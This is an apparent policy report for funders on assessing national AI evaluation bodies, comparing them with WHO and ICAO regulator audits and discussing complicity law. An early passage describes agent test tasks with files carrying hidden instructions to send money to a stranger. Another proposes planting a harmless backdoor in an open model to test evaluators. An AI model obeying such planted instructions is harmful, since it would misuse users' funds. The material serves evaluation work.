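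*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2025 exercise, which tested agents in two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of private information, and the United Kingdom led the other on hacking. In Singapore's strand, agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send money to a stranger. Human reviewers judged that the stronger model passed about 46 per cent of its attempts and the weaker model 23 per cent. These pass rates were lower than in the earlier exercise, though the models and tasks were different.

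The two automatic judges also did worse. One disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of attempts, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. They were usually too lenient. If a body's judge disagrees with human experts on 20 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of those errors are lenient, the body will report a pass rate ten points too high (15 minus 5). A 100-run repeat usually misses an error of that size, and a second team that uses the same judge will never find it.

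The agent exercise also shows the limits of a small sample. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a standard error of about four points, so smaller gaps are not a reliable basis for ranking languages or models. Seah and colleagues avoided this problem by giving more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures. A funder can check whether a body's own reports are as cautious.

### Setting a test with a known answer

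In a known-answer test, the assessor gives a laboratory a sample whose correct result the assessor already knows. This avoids the weakness of the re-run, because the funder compares the body's result with the correct one and not with another team's. There are at least three ways to prepare such a sample for AI.

The cheapest check uses a set of answers from AI models that several experts have already graded. The body grades them with its usual method, and the funder counts the errors. This tests directly for the fault that the joint exercises revealed.

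A harder sample is a model with a planted fault. The funder's experts train an open model to misbehave in one known way, for instance to reveal a made-up password whenever a request mentions a certain town. They hand it over with an untouched copy, because a body that reported a fault in everything would otherwise get full marks. The planted fault should be harmless, so that nobody has to build a dangerous model for the test.

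The third is a faulty set-up, such as test code that sets the maximum answer length too low. Staff who read their logs will notice that the answers stop mid-sentence.

A single sample is a weak test of competence. Suppose a weak body gets each sample right 70 per cent of the time and a sound one 98 per cent. One sample catches only 30 per cent of weak bodies. Setting five and requiring all five to be right catches 83 per cent and wrongly fails about 10 per cent of sound bodies, which is close to the check that paid for itself in the earlier example. This works only if the samples are different in kind. If they are alike, a body that makes the same mistake every time will get all five right or all five wrong, and the extra four add nothing.

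The right answer to a test sample can be in doubt. In the multilingual exercise, one prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so a helpful answer was lawful. A foreign funder that writes its samples without local advice risks failing a body that has correctly applied its own country's law, so the funder should have local experts agree the answers first.

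Staff who know that a sample is a test will take more care than usual, a problem that medical and forensic laboratories also have. The funder and the head of the body can agree that some ordinary-looking jobs in the coming year will be tests, without saying which. This is fairer than testing a foreign government's staff without warning, and it finds almost as many problems.

### Whether the body ran the tests itself

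Joint exercises look like good evidence that a member can test AI systems, but an institute can appear on the cover of a report without having run a model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined who did what. They call their framework PAAI, after its four headings:

- **Power** has two parts. Design authority is the right to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing, data, money and model access.
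- **Access** means the terms on which others supply those resources, including how long they last and who can withdraw them.
- **Adequacy** means that the test is rigorous and fits the place where people will use the system.
- **Independence** means that the body can choose its targets, run its tests, publish and carry on without anyone's approval.

They then applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, using public documents. Three researchers coded each case separately and settled their differences by discussion.

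| Pattern | Projects | Who designed the work | Who controlled the resources | Independence of the African team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Kenya's part in the multilingual and agent exercises; a Georgia Tech audit of medical models; a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | Outsiders, though Kenya shared in the agent exercise | Outsiders | None or minimal; not assessed for Georgia Tech and Barcelona |
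| Dependent innovation | Three African-language benchmarks (Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench); a Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark; a Rwandan review of AI in universities | African teams | Outsiders, or no resources needed | Partial; the critique and the review controlled only their own analysis |
| Constrained independence | Sunbird AI (speech recognition, Uganda); Lelapa AI (a language model, South Africa); SAfriSenti (the mood of tweets, South Africa) | African teams | African teams, partly outsiders for Lelapa | High, but partial for Lelapa |

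Teams that designed their own work but did not control the resources reached partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues concede that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Some individual cases are more useful to a funder than this pattern. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans to the Barcelona team but lacked the expertise and authority to do the analysis themselves. Donated computing would have changed little, because the team trained its model on one ordinary graphics card. Sunbird, one of the two projects with high independence, used about 20 hours of high-end processor time, which the Hewlett Foundation paid for.

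A funder should treat Adan and colleagues' independence labels as judgements. They say they count a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control and a company's free credits as only partly so. Yet they label Uhura and AfroBench wholly dependent on outsiders and Lelapa partly independent, though all three ran on credits. The rule also overstates the independence that foundation grants give, since a grant can lapse just as credits can. They do conclude that short project grants suit standing institutions badly, which is relevant to choosing the form of support.

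They also coded each member institute's role in the three joint exercises. Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran models in all three. Kenya's role grew. Its staff graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise, and in the agent exercise they wrote ten new tasks, with tools, on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules, and there is no public record of Kenya running a model. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automatic judges were least reliable, yet Kenya, the institute best placed to notice their errors, had little control over them.

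Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs either, so poverty is not a sufficient explanation. Both institutes may have agreed to specialise. Adan and colleagues stress that they cannot tell from their sources whether an institute chose its role or had it imposed, and that a report may leave out work that took place.

Official summaries are not enough to establish what an institute can do itself. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan as one of the leaders of the agent exercise, while Adan and colleagues found that Japan had done translation, grading and checks on the grading. The department's paper also thanks five outside organisations for Australia's technical expertise in the exercise. Using outside experts is sensible, but a funder who wants to know whether an institute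 can repeat a test has to find out whether those contractors will still be available.

For Kenya, the funder could ask the institute's staff to run their own ten fraud tasks on a machine and a model account that the staff control. It could learn more from this in an afternoon than from coding. If the staff succeed, the missing record was only a gap in the paperwork, and if they fail, the funder will see whether they lack money, model access or training.

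### Interviews, legal powers and past reports

Interviews work best when they cover specific events. The funder can ask the engineer who ran a published test to open the logs, find a run that went wrong and explain what the team did next. Competent testers have many such examples. The funder should interview engineers and managers separately and ask each who could run the test again if the most experienced person left. Answers that staff give in front of a ministry official are less reliable.

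A body's legal powers affect which models it can examine, and how deeply. The European Commission may get deeper access than ordinary customers have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI and favours the draft EU rules, reports that they would let the Commission's evaluators examine a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the machines it runs on. The evaluators could also have the same access as the developer's own employees. The draft may change, and few other governments could ask for as much. The British institute received Mythos without any power to demand it, so the lack of legal powers should not count heavily against a body that can show voluntary agreements.

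The founding law or decree and the contracts with developers are especially important for judging whether a body can publish its findings freely. The funder should find out who appoints and can dismiss the director, whether a minister approves reports, and whether a developer can delay or veto a finding about its own model. If a body refuses to show these contracts, even in confidence, the funder has reason to doubt it.

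The record of past reports is the best evidence that the law works as written. A funder should look for a report that embarrassed the government, a sponsor or a large company, and check how long it took to appear. A lack of such reports is harder to interpret. If about three in ten honest reports would contain bad news, an honest body would have an under 3 per cent chance of publishing ten reports without any. With three reports, the chance is 34 per cent, so a new body's clean record shows very little. The multilingual and agent exercises do not help here, because the institutes concealed which model got which score, so a member could take part in both without ever publishing an unwelcome result about a named product.

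A list of planned tests can show a funder what the finished reports leave out. The Network recommends preregistration, in which testers write down their questions and methods and have them approved before they start. If a body lists twelve planned tests and publishes results for nine, the funder can ask about the other three, some of which may have failed for ordinary technical reasons.

### What secrecy leaves unanswerable

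UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the institutes agree tests should be open and, in principle, repeatable. They have not agreed on what to withhold. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except for data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tests and for ways around a model's safeguards. These exceptions are reasonable, but they cover the tests whose errors would do the most damage. Chemical and biological misuse and offensive hacking are also among the British institute's priorities.

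A funder can check some of this work indirectly. A partner institute whose staff hold security clearance can re-run a secret test and tell the funder only whether the results agreed. The funder can also set known-answer tests on a harmless task that needs the same skills. Both measures help the funder judge whether the body's tests are sound, but they don't show what its staff do on other days.

A funder can gather only limited evidence about whether an evaluation body shares its tools or methods with other parts of government. If it pays for the body's computing, it can check the bills to see whether usage fits the published tests. It can also compare the staff list with the names on reports and ask which agencies receive the confidential ones. But a tester can copy software to another ministry's machine or explain a method to a colleague without leaving anything for the funder to find,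 so a clean inspection doesn't prove that this has never happened.

This reduces the expected value of checking. The earlier example counted a body as unsound if it was incompetent or likely to lend itself to misuse. The five-sample check catches 83 per cent of the incompetent bodies and none of the competent ones that a government would misuse. If the competent ones make up half of all unsound bodies, the check catches about 42 per cent overall, and a funder who relies on it loses about $0.45 million on average. The check pays for itself only if at least two-thirds of unsound bodies are incompetent. Where the share is lower, the funder has to judge the government as well as the laboratory.

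### Accreditation and the AEF-1 standard

A funder might prefer to rely on a third party's certification of a body's competence. No one seems to grade AI evaluation bodies the way the World Health Organization grades medicines regulators, but two standards come close to meeting this need.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories of any kind. An accreditation body sends assessors, who inspect the laboratory and watch its staff at work. The laboratory must show that its staff are competent, its methods suit their purpose and its results carry an estimate of uncertainty. It must also keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. The assessment covers most of what a funder wants to know about whether the work is sound and repeatable, and the assessors return regularly,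 which few funders would do.

The certificate covers only the tests or fields it lists. AI benchmarks change within months and red teams improvise, so an accredited body may do much of its important work outside the certificate. Some accreditors let a laboratory update its methods within an agreed field, which would help, but they would also need assessors who understand AI testing. The standard requires impartiality, but it was developed around laboratories that report to a customer and keep the customer's information confidential, so a laboratory can meet it in full without ever publishing an unwelcome result. The standard also doesn't cover what trained staff do for another ministry.

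AEF-1, first issued by the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations of AI. As Adan and colleagues describe it, the evaluator should at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally to examine its internal workings. It should have enough computing and time, explain its methods, and decide for itself what to test and how to present the results. AEF-1 addresses independence more directly than ISO/IEC 17025 does.

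AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and covers the conditions of the work, so a body could have ideal access and still grade the answers badly. It also assumes that the evaluator has access. Adan and colleagues found that none of the eight African-run evaluations they could measure against it documented all the conditions, and they say few academic evaluations anywhere would. They object that well-resourced organisations wrote most of the standard. A funder that made AEF-1 an entry requirement would shut out many of the bodies that most need support.

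The body can attach a short form to each report stating what access the developer gave, how many days the testers had, and who outside the team saw the draft and could change it. Re-running the tests would not reveal these facts. If a developer allowed three days for a test that needed three weeks, readers should know before they rely on the result.

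## What assessment and support did for medicines and aviation regulators

Unlike funders of AI evaluation bodies, funders of medicines regulators and aviation authorities can start from an assessment that another organization has already made. The World Health Organization (WHO) has assessed medicines regulators since 1997. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for international flying, has run compulsory audits of aviation authorities since 1999. Both also arrange help for regulators that do badly, so there is a long record of what assessment and support can achieve together.

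### How WHO grades a medicines regulator

A medicines regulator decides which drugs and vaccines companies may sell in its country and keeps watch on those already on sale. WHO's first assessments covered only vaccines, according to PAHO's *The WHO global benchmarking tool (GBT)*, a page from WHO's office for the Americas. After several revisions, WHO published the present version of its Global Benchmarking Tool in November 2018. The tool covers the national system as a whole and eight functions within it:

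- deciding which products may go on sale;
- collecting and acting on reports of side effects;
- searching the market for fake or substandard products;
- licensing the businesses that make and handle medicines;
- inspecting those businesses;
- testing products in a laboratory;
- overseeing clinical trials;
- checking each batch of a vaccine before its release.

Assessors rate the regulator on detailed requirements called sub-indicators. Javier Guzman counts 268 of them, sorted into nine categories that cut across the functions, including quality and risk management. According to PAHO's *New revision of WHO Global Benchmarking Tool (GBT)*, WHO wrote a fact sheet for every sub-indicator so that different teams would rate the same evidence alike. The Gates Foundation's *WHO Global Benchmarking Tool* says the foundation supported this work because nobody had agreed what a good regulator looked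 like, so weak ones had no reliable way to improve or to get credit for improving.

The result is a maturity level from 1 to 4. At level 1, a country has some parts of a regulatory system but no formal approach. At level 2, the system is still developing and mostly reacts to problems. At level 3, it is stable and works well, and at level 4, it is advanced and keeps improving.

WHO (2023) sets out the process in a manual for assessors and regulators:

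1. The government asks WHO for an assessment, and WHO decides which requests to take first.
2. After an introductory visit, the regulator marks itself against the tool and WHO verifies the marks.
3. A team makes a preparatory visit and then the formal assessment. It can go along on one of the regulator's own inspections to watch the staff at work.
4. An institutional development plan sets out how to close the gaps.
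5. WHO makes a follow-up visit and later assesses the regulator again. A regulator that disagrees with the outcome can appeal.

In a 2014 resolution, the World Health Assembly asked WHO to assess regulators, help them write improvement plans and give them technical support. WHO cites the resolution as the basis for this work.

Self-assessment is the easier step, and 45 medicines regulators in WHO's African region, about 96 per cent, had completed it by 2025, but WHO had formally assessed only 15 (WHO, 2025). The number at level 3 rose from two in 2018 to seven. WHO probably found some of those seven because it assessed more countries, so the increase overstates how much the regulators improved.

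The African total reached ten in August 2026, when Mozambique joined Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, according to a WHO release that WebWire published as *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. Worldwide, 56 of WHO's 194 member states had systems at level 3 or 4 in April 2022, up from 50 in October 2018. That count probably includes rich countries that never went through the formal process. WHO last revised its public list of regulators at levels 3 and 4 on 24 August 2026.

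### Zimbabwe's climb to level 4

In 2018, Tanzania became the first African country to reach WHO maturity level 3, according to The Herald's *Zimbabwe makes strides in medicine regulation*. WHO began its first benchmarking of the Medicines Control Authority of Zimbabwe in 2021 and completed it in May 2024, placing the authority at level 3, according to The Herald's *Zim among six African countries to reach WHO Maturity Level 3*. Between those dates, the authority carried out WHO's critical recommendations.

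A WHO team was due back from 27 April to 1 May 2026 to set the current level and update the improvement plan, according to 263Chat's *Zim Targets Continental First in High-Stakes WHO Health Review* (2026). The authority reached level 4 in July, according to Manyasi's newspaper opinion piece *What China's biotechnology rise means for Zimbabwe* (2026). Sathguru's *Regulatory Spotlight*, a consultancy blog post, lists Singapore, South Korea and Saudi Arabia as the only countries to reach that level earlier. Neither the opinion piece nor the blog post is a strong source. WHO's August release does not confirm level 4. It mentions Zimbabwe only as one of the countries that have reached level 3, which would also be true of a country at level 4.

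If the July date is right, Zimbabwe took about five years from its first assessment to the top grade. Two of its officials took part in WHO's 2015 consultations on the assessment tools, so the authority knew early what assessors would look for. A funder should not expect a new institution to move as fast.

The cost of moving a step up the scale is unclear. In the Mozambique release, WHO's chief scientist credits "sustained investment in regulatory capacity", but the release does not include the amount or the funder.

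Staff numbers are easier to find. *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)* compares the seven regulators that share work in East Africa, whose inspectors check whether factories follow good manufacturing practice (GMP).

| Regulator | Population (millions) | Staff | Factory inspectors | Inspectors per million people | Standing with WHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 61.7 | 350 | 92 | 1.5 | Level 3 |
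| Rwanda | 13.2 | Not given | 12 | 0.9 | Level 3 since December 2024 |
| Uganda | 50 | 400 | 37 | 0.7 | Working on an improvement plan |
| Kenya | 55.7 | 195 | 31 | 0.6 | Level 2, working on a plan |
| South Sudan | 13 | 40 | 3 | 0.2 | Working on an improvement plan |
| Burundi | 13 | 33 | 2 | 0.2 | Working on an improvement plan |
| Zanzibar | 1.8 | 176 | 10 | 5.6 | Working on an improvement plan |

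*Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)* dates Tanzania's grade to April 2019, a few months later than The Herald does. Rwanda reached level 3 with a third of Uganda's inspectors, so a regulator does not need to be large to reach that level. On the mainland, the two countries that reached level 3 have the most inspectors per person, but Zanzibar has far more per person than either and has not reached it. Seven regulators are too few to show whether the number of inspectors per person makes a difference.

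### Why governments want the grade, and who pays for it

A higher grade can bring more sales and investment to a country that makes medicines. Vaccines from a country at level 1 or 2 are not eligible for WHO prequalification, which United Nations agencies rely on when they buy for poorer countries. The Standard's *Kenya in a drive to attain WHO medicine production level* reports that Kenya, now at level 2, hopes level 3 will attract investors and open export markets. The newspaper gives December as the target, while the health minister it quotes allows eighteen months.

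Regulators at level 3 can also use one another's decisions. GIZ's *African Medicines Agency Debuts at the African Union Summit* describes the German aid agency's support for an agreement under which African regulators at that level rely on each other's work. A small regulator can then assign its few experts to products that nobody else has checked.

All this makes a high grade valuable to regulators, which puts pressure on WHO. WHO also has an obvious interest in finding that a regulator has improved, because it helps the regulator fix its faults and then judges whether the help worked. In 2026 WHO added a panel of outside experts who advise whether its findings support a proposed grade of level 3 or 4. Mozambique was among the first countries to go through this process. The panel also considered South Africa, whose regulator, SAHPRA (2026), announced that it had kept its level 3 grade for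 vaccines after a new assessment. South Africa first earned that grade in 2022. Each grade covers only specified products, and WHO can reassess it.

WHO, which assesses national medicines regulators, also depends on donors. Its *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) thanks, among others, the Gates Foundation, the European Commission, the vaccine fund Gavi, and the governments of Belgium, Japan and South Korea. After deep cuts in aid, WHO reorganised in 2025 and the department lost 35 experienced staff. If several funders wanted a similar assessor for AI evaluation bodies, they would have to pay for it for decades, and a year of aid cuts would hurt both the assessor and the bodies it assesses.

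### Reviewing medicines together in East Africa

Assessment shows a regulator what it lacks, while joint review lets a weak regulator work beside a strong one on real applications. The East African Community, a bloc of neighbouring states, began harmonising its medicines rules in 2012 and started joint reviews in 2015. Companies apply in a common format that officials from the region drew up in 2014, according to *Evaluation of the effectiveness and efficiency of the East African community*.

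*Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community* describes the procedure's timetable. A company sends its application to Tanzania's regulator, which checks by day 10 that it is complete. Uganda's regulator leads the factory inspection. Two national regulators finish a first review by day 65, and all seven discuss it by day 90. They may then send the company up to three rounds of questions, each lasting about 180 days. The recommendation should reach the Community's secretariat by day 270 and the company by day 300.

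These targets allow only one round of questions, since 90 and 180 days add up to 270. A company that needed all three rounds would finish about a year late, even if everyone else met their deadlines.

The results looked good at first. Mashingia reports in *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* that national assessments took about 24 months in 2012, and 8 to 14 months by 2017 for products that went through joint review. The regulators considered 83 applications in ten sessions and recommended 36. The median time from application to final decision was 372 days.

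After a regional recommendation, the company still has to apply to each country for a licence, and all five of the national authorities that Mashingia examined far exceeded the 116-day target for granting approval. Adding 116 days to 372 gives 488 days, or about 16 months, before a typical product could go on sale. Medians can't strictly be added, but the true figure is probably higher because the authorities took so much longer than the target. If the original 24 months ran until the national licence was granted, the scheme cut the wait by less than a third.

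The scheme also stayed small. *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities* reports that in about ten years the regulators held 25 joint assessments, reviewed about 202 products and recommended 107. That is about 20 products reviewed a year for the whole region. The slowest parts were administrative. Officials took longer than the 30 days allowed to approve and send the letters telling companies the result.

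These figures can't show that joint review caused the improvement, because they compare the same region before and after, and regulators there were changing in other ways at the time. Companies also chose which products to submit, and may have chosen the easy ones. The people who measured the results often had ties to the scheme. *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines of authorities* (Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues, 2024) had eleven authors, seven of whom worked for the regulators under review. Insiders know where the delays are and can get the records, but an outsider would be freer to say the scheme was disappointing.

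The evaluations mainly measure speed, so a regulator that quickly approved a bad medicine would improve the figures. A funder would most want to know whether Burundi's regulator, which has two factory inspectors, makes better decisions after years of working alongside Tanzania's, but approval times don't measure that.

### How ICAO audits aviation authorities

ICAO audits a country's aviation authority, not its airlines. Its auditors ask several hundred questions on eight subjects, including pilots' licences, airworthiness, accident investigation and air traffic services. They might ask whether the law lets inspectors ground an unsafe aircraft, or whether the authority employs enough people qualified to inspect one. The authority first answers the questions itself and supplies evidence. Auditors then visit and mark each answer as satisfactory or not. The country writes a plan to correct the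 failures, and ICAO can send a team back to check whether it has corrected them.

The effective implementation score is the share of applicable questions that a country answers satisfactorily. A country that satisfies 315 of 700 applicable questions scores 45 per cent. To reach 60 per cent, the goal ICAO set in the 2010s for the weakest countries, it would need to satisfy another 105. If 150 of its failures concern missing regulations, manuals and forms, it could pass 60 per cent by writing documents, without inspecting any more aircraft. Countries do seem to find the paperwork easier, since the world's average scores have tended to be lowest on qualified technical staff.

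A country can also have one dangerous fault that its percentage score doesn't reveal, so ICAO publishes a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, if a country lets an operator fly without meeting the minimum requirements and the risk is immediate. Thailand received one in June 2015 over the way it had certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights after the audit. Thailand set up a new aviation authority, hired experts from the British regulator's consulting arm and recertified its airlines. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017.

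The American regulator keeps a separate list of countries whose oversight it considers inadequate, and Thailand was on it from December 2015 to April 2025. Thailand fixed the fault that ICAO had singled out in a little over two years, but took nearly ten to satisfy the American regulator about its system as a whole.

Indonesia's score on ICAO's safety audits changed faster than most. In 2007, after several crashes, the United States downgraded the country's safety rating and the European Union banned all its airlines. Australia's help included paying for a programme to train Indonesian inspectors and accident investigators. ICAO's 2014 audit still gave Indonesia only about 45 per cent, but by late 2017 the score was about 80. The United States restored its rating in 2016, and the EU lifted the last of its bans in 2018. The low score after seven years of foreign help suggests that training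 alone did little to raise it. The score rose while the government was pressing to reopen foreign routes, though the earlier training may have made the rise possible.

Support has been slower to work where countries have less to gain commercially. In Africa, ICAO's regional offices send experts to help authorities carry out their plans, and groups of neighbouring countries share inspectors. African ministers agreed that all their countries should reach 60 per cent implementation of ICAO's safety standards by the end of 2017, but many missed the deadline.

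### Whether better grades mean fewer deaths

A higher assessment score is good evidence that a regulator has changed something, but much weaker evidence that fewer people die. In aviation, the numbers involved make any effect on deaths hard to test.

If airlines in two countries each make 50,000 flights a year, and fatal crashes average one per million flights in the first country and four per million in the second, the first should expect 0.5 fatal crashes over ten years and the second 2. Assuming crashes are independent, the chance of a decade without one is e^−0.5, or about 61 per cent, in the first country and e^−2, or about 14 per cent, in the second. A funder who judged its support by a single country's crash record would therefore often reach the wrong conclusion about whether it had worked.

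Researchers can pool data from many countries, but those with high scores are usually richer and have newer aircraft, better airports and more experienced crews, so wealth explains part of any link between scores and deaths.

An audit of one country's aviation authority also doesn't cover everything that keeps its passengers safe. In October 2018, about a year after Indonesia's score reached 80, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Java and killed all 189 people on board. Investigators blamed the aircraft's design and the way the American regulator had approved it, along with poor maintenance and crew mistakes. The United States scores well in ICAO's audits. Indonesia had relied on that approval, as nearly every country relies on another's for aircraft, and as African medicines regulators are beginning to rely on each other's decisions. Relying on another regulator saves a great deal of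 work, but it also spreads any mistake that regulator makes.

Medicines are easier to study. WHO estimated in 2017 that about one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries is substandard or falsified. A researcher can buy tablets from ordinary shops, test them, and repeat this some years after a regulator gets help. Each survey would need about 430 samples to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in bad products from 10 per cent to 5, at the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, and about 1,350 to detect a fall from 10 per cent to 7. An aid ministry could afford either. A fall would not prove that the regulator was responsible unless a similar country without the support showed no such change.

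WHO surveys medicine quality but doesn't use the results to advertise its grades. In its release on Mozambique, it promises patients greater assurance but gives no figure for bad medicines on sale before or after. A regulator can also do well while the broader health system is in trouble. Manyasi notes that Zimbabwe still has to fill 14,069 additional health posts.

Judging by its rules, WHO doesn't seem to regard level 3 as proof of good performance. It created a separate status, the WHO-listed authority, for regulators whose decisions others can trust. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Benchmarking Tool Made “More Transparent” In Evaluating Regulatory Authorities* explains that this status replaces "stringent regulatory authority", a label that depended on ties to an international body that harmonises drug rules. According to Devex, a regulator needs level 3 before it can apply, and must then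 pass a separate evaluation of its performance. A funder could likewise treat an AI body's good checklist score as a reason to examine its actual work.

### What AI testing lacks

Medicines and aviation regulators had several advantages that made grading possible, and AI evaluation bodies share few of them.

Assessors of aviation and medicines regulators had existing standards to work from. ICAO's auditors compare a country with standards that governments have agreed since the 1940s, and a drug laboratory can look up how much active ingredient a tablet should contain. The AI institutes have only the partial guidance they finished in July 2026. Fixed requirements for AI testing would also go out of date quickly, whereas WHO has kept the same revision of its assessment tool since 2018. Assessors would do better to check whether an AI institute notices and replaces outdated tests than to list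 the tests it should run.

Medicines and aircraft are also physical objects that an inspector can get hold of. A regulator in a poor country can buy a tablet from a market stall and test it without the maker's permission. Few AI evaluation bodies can do the same with the most advanced models, because they can reach them only through the developer. Grading could start with open models, which are easier to get access to, and with the software a government buys for its own hospitals, since the contract can require access.

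The trade incentive would be the hardest advantage to reproduce in AI testing. When ICAO flagged Thailand, Thai airlines lost business, which gave the government a stronger reason to act than any grant could. If Kenya's AI institute is weak, Kenyan companies don't lose foreign customers, and the American companies whose models Kenyans use lose nothing either. Buyers could create a similar incentive. For example, a development bank that pays for hospital software could accept test reports only from bodies that have passed an outside assessment. A good grade would then bring a testing body work and perhaps fees. The assessor would also face pressure to be generous, as WHO has, so it would need an outside panel from the start.

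A single grade for a whole AI evaluation body would probably mislead. WHO gave South Africa's medicines regulator level 3 specifically for vaccines. An assessor could similarly grade a body for auditing welfare software and leave its secret tests of AI models' hacking or biological weapons capabilities ungraded.

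## How to judge the risk of complicity

A funder has to judge both whether an evaluation body is competent and whether supporting it would make the funder complicit in what the government does. Checking competence alone is not enough, because greater skill makes a body more useful to an abusive ministry.

*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. This is narrower than critics' frequent use of the word for any dealings with a bad regime. The paper is a short summary of a 2013 book by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin.

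### What counts as complicity

Committing a wrong together with someone goes further than complicity. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to their book, gives the example of consultants who commit a wrong alongside a regime by adapting and installing a biometric database so that it can track innocent people. A researcher who improved the face-recognition method that such a database uses contributed to the harm without joining in the wrong, and may deserve no blame.

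Condoning a wrong is not complicity if it has no effect. A funder that condones last year's arrests by saying nothing did not thereby contribute to them. But if the police conclude from its silence that the funding will continue, and arrest more people as a result, the funder has contributed to the new arrests. A foundation that has no dealings with those police and does nothing to stop them is not complicit, though its failure to prevent a wrong may breach some other duty.

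The threshold for complicity is low. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, a medical ethics paper, explains that the contribution must not be involuntary or accidental. The contributor must also know that it is contributing and that something wrong is going on, or be culpably ignorant of this. It does not need to share the wrongdoer's aims.

Above the threshold, Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They put the blame for it in a formula:

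blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on how freely it acted and how much it knew. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and so bears no blame. B is how bad the wrong is, C is the size of the contribution, and S is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

A funder can use the formula to compare versions of a grant, though it has no units. Suppose a foundation gives freely and is well informed (R = 0.9), there is a risk that police will track dissidents (B = 0.8), and the foundation does not share that purpose (S = 0). A general statistics course that a few trainees later use in police work might have a C of 0.05, for a blame score of 0.036. A course on face recognition for the police unit itself might have a C of 0.5, for a score of 0.36, ten times as much. These inputs are guesses, and two honest funders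 would choose different ones. The formula also leaves out any good the grant does.

*An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper about services for drug users, describes an account of complicity on which a funder could not excuse itself by saying that the government would have got the help elsewhere. On this account, someone who sells a murderer the gun is complicit even if the murderer could have bought another. But Lepora and Goodin's C depends partly on how essential the contribution was, so help that is easy to replace counts for less. A funder that installs the British institute's testing software for a secret police unit and trains the staff has still helped that unit, even though anyone can download the software.

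### The legal test for governments

International law has a stricter test for a government that helps another government. The International Law Commission, a UN body of independent legal experts, adopted it in 2001 as Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility. A state that aids another in an internationally wrongful act is responsible for that aid if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Article 16 had become customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

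Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, sets out the conditions for complicity. Money, equipment and technical help can count as aid, but expressions of approval don't, and on the traditional view neither do omissions. The aid need not have been essential to the act, but according to the commission's commentary it must have contributed "significantly". Elsewhere the commentary mentions contributions of only a minor degree. Moynihan thinks the stricter wording should prevail.

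Moynihan illustrates the limit of complicity with a state that gives ten jeeps to another state's traffic police. The gift frees the recipient's older jeeps, which it then uses in abuses against a rebel group. She doubts that this link is close enough for complicity, because otherwise no state could help to build another's institutions unless the recipient had a spotless record. But if the giver knew that the older jeeps would go to the rebel area, that knowledge would suggest a link. Similarly, a donor that pays for an evaluation body's processors may free the state's own machines for surveillance.

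Article 16 does not make a state responsible for helping another state break a privacy treaty that the helper has not joined, because the act must be wrongful for the helper too. Customary rules, however, bind both states.

Lawyers disagree most about the helper's state of mind. Actual knowledge or near-certainty is enough. During the drafting the Netherlands proposed adding "should have known", but the commission did not take this up, so carelessness is probably not enough. Wilful blindness, a deliberate effort to avoid learning of illegality despite credible evidence, falls between carelessness and knowledge. Moynihan concludes that it satisfies the knowledge condition. She does not find a general duty to make enquiries, but a state that ignores court judgments or the reports of independent monitors risks being found wilfully blind. Facts that embassy staff know may count as known to the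 state, even if the minister who signed the grant never heard them.

The text of Article 16 requires only that the helper know of the wrong, but the commission's commentary adds that the helper must have intended to facilitate it. Those who put the text first argue that an intent requirement would leave almost nobody responsible. Their opponents reply that most governments wanted the requirement in the negotiations, and that a rule based on knowledge alone would discourage ordinary cooperation. Moynihan thinks, on the whole, that the rule requires both knowledge and intent.

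How much this matters depends on what intent means, which the commentary does not define. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which Moynihan uses with caution as a guide, counts people as intending a result if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Under that definition, a donor that is sure its equipment will lead to abuse intends the abuse even if it regrets it, but the same donor does not intend the abuse if intent means purpose.

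Article 16 applies to states, and the commission has drafted a similar rule for international organisations. A foundation answers to the national laws of the places where it works, and to its own conscience. Lepora and Goodin count culpable ignorance as a basis for complicity and the law probably doesn't, so a lawful grant can still make the funder morally complicit.

### Five questions to ask before paying

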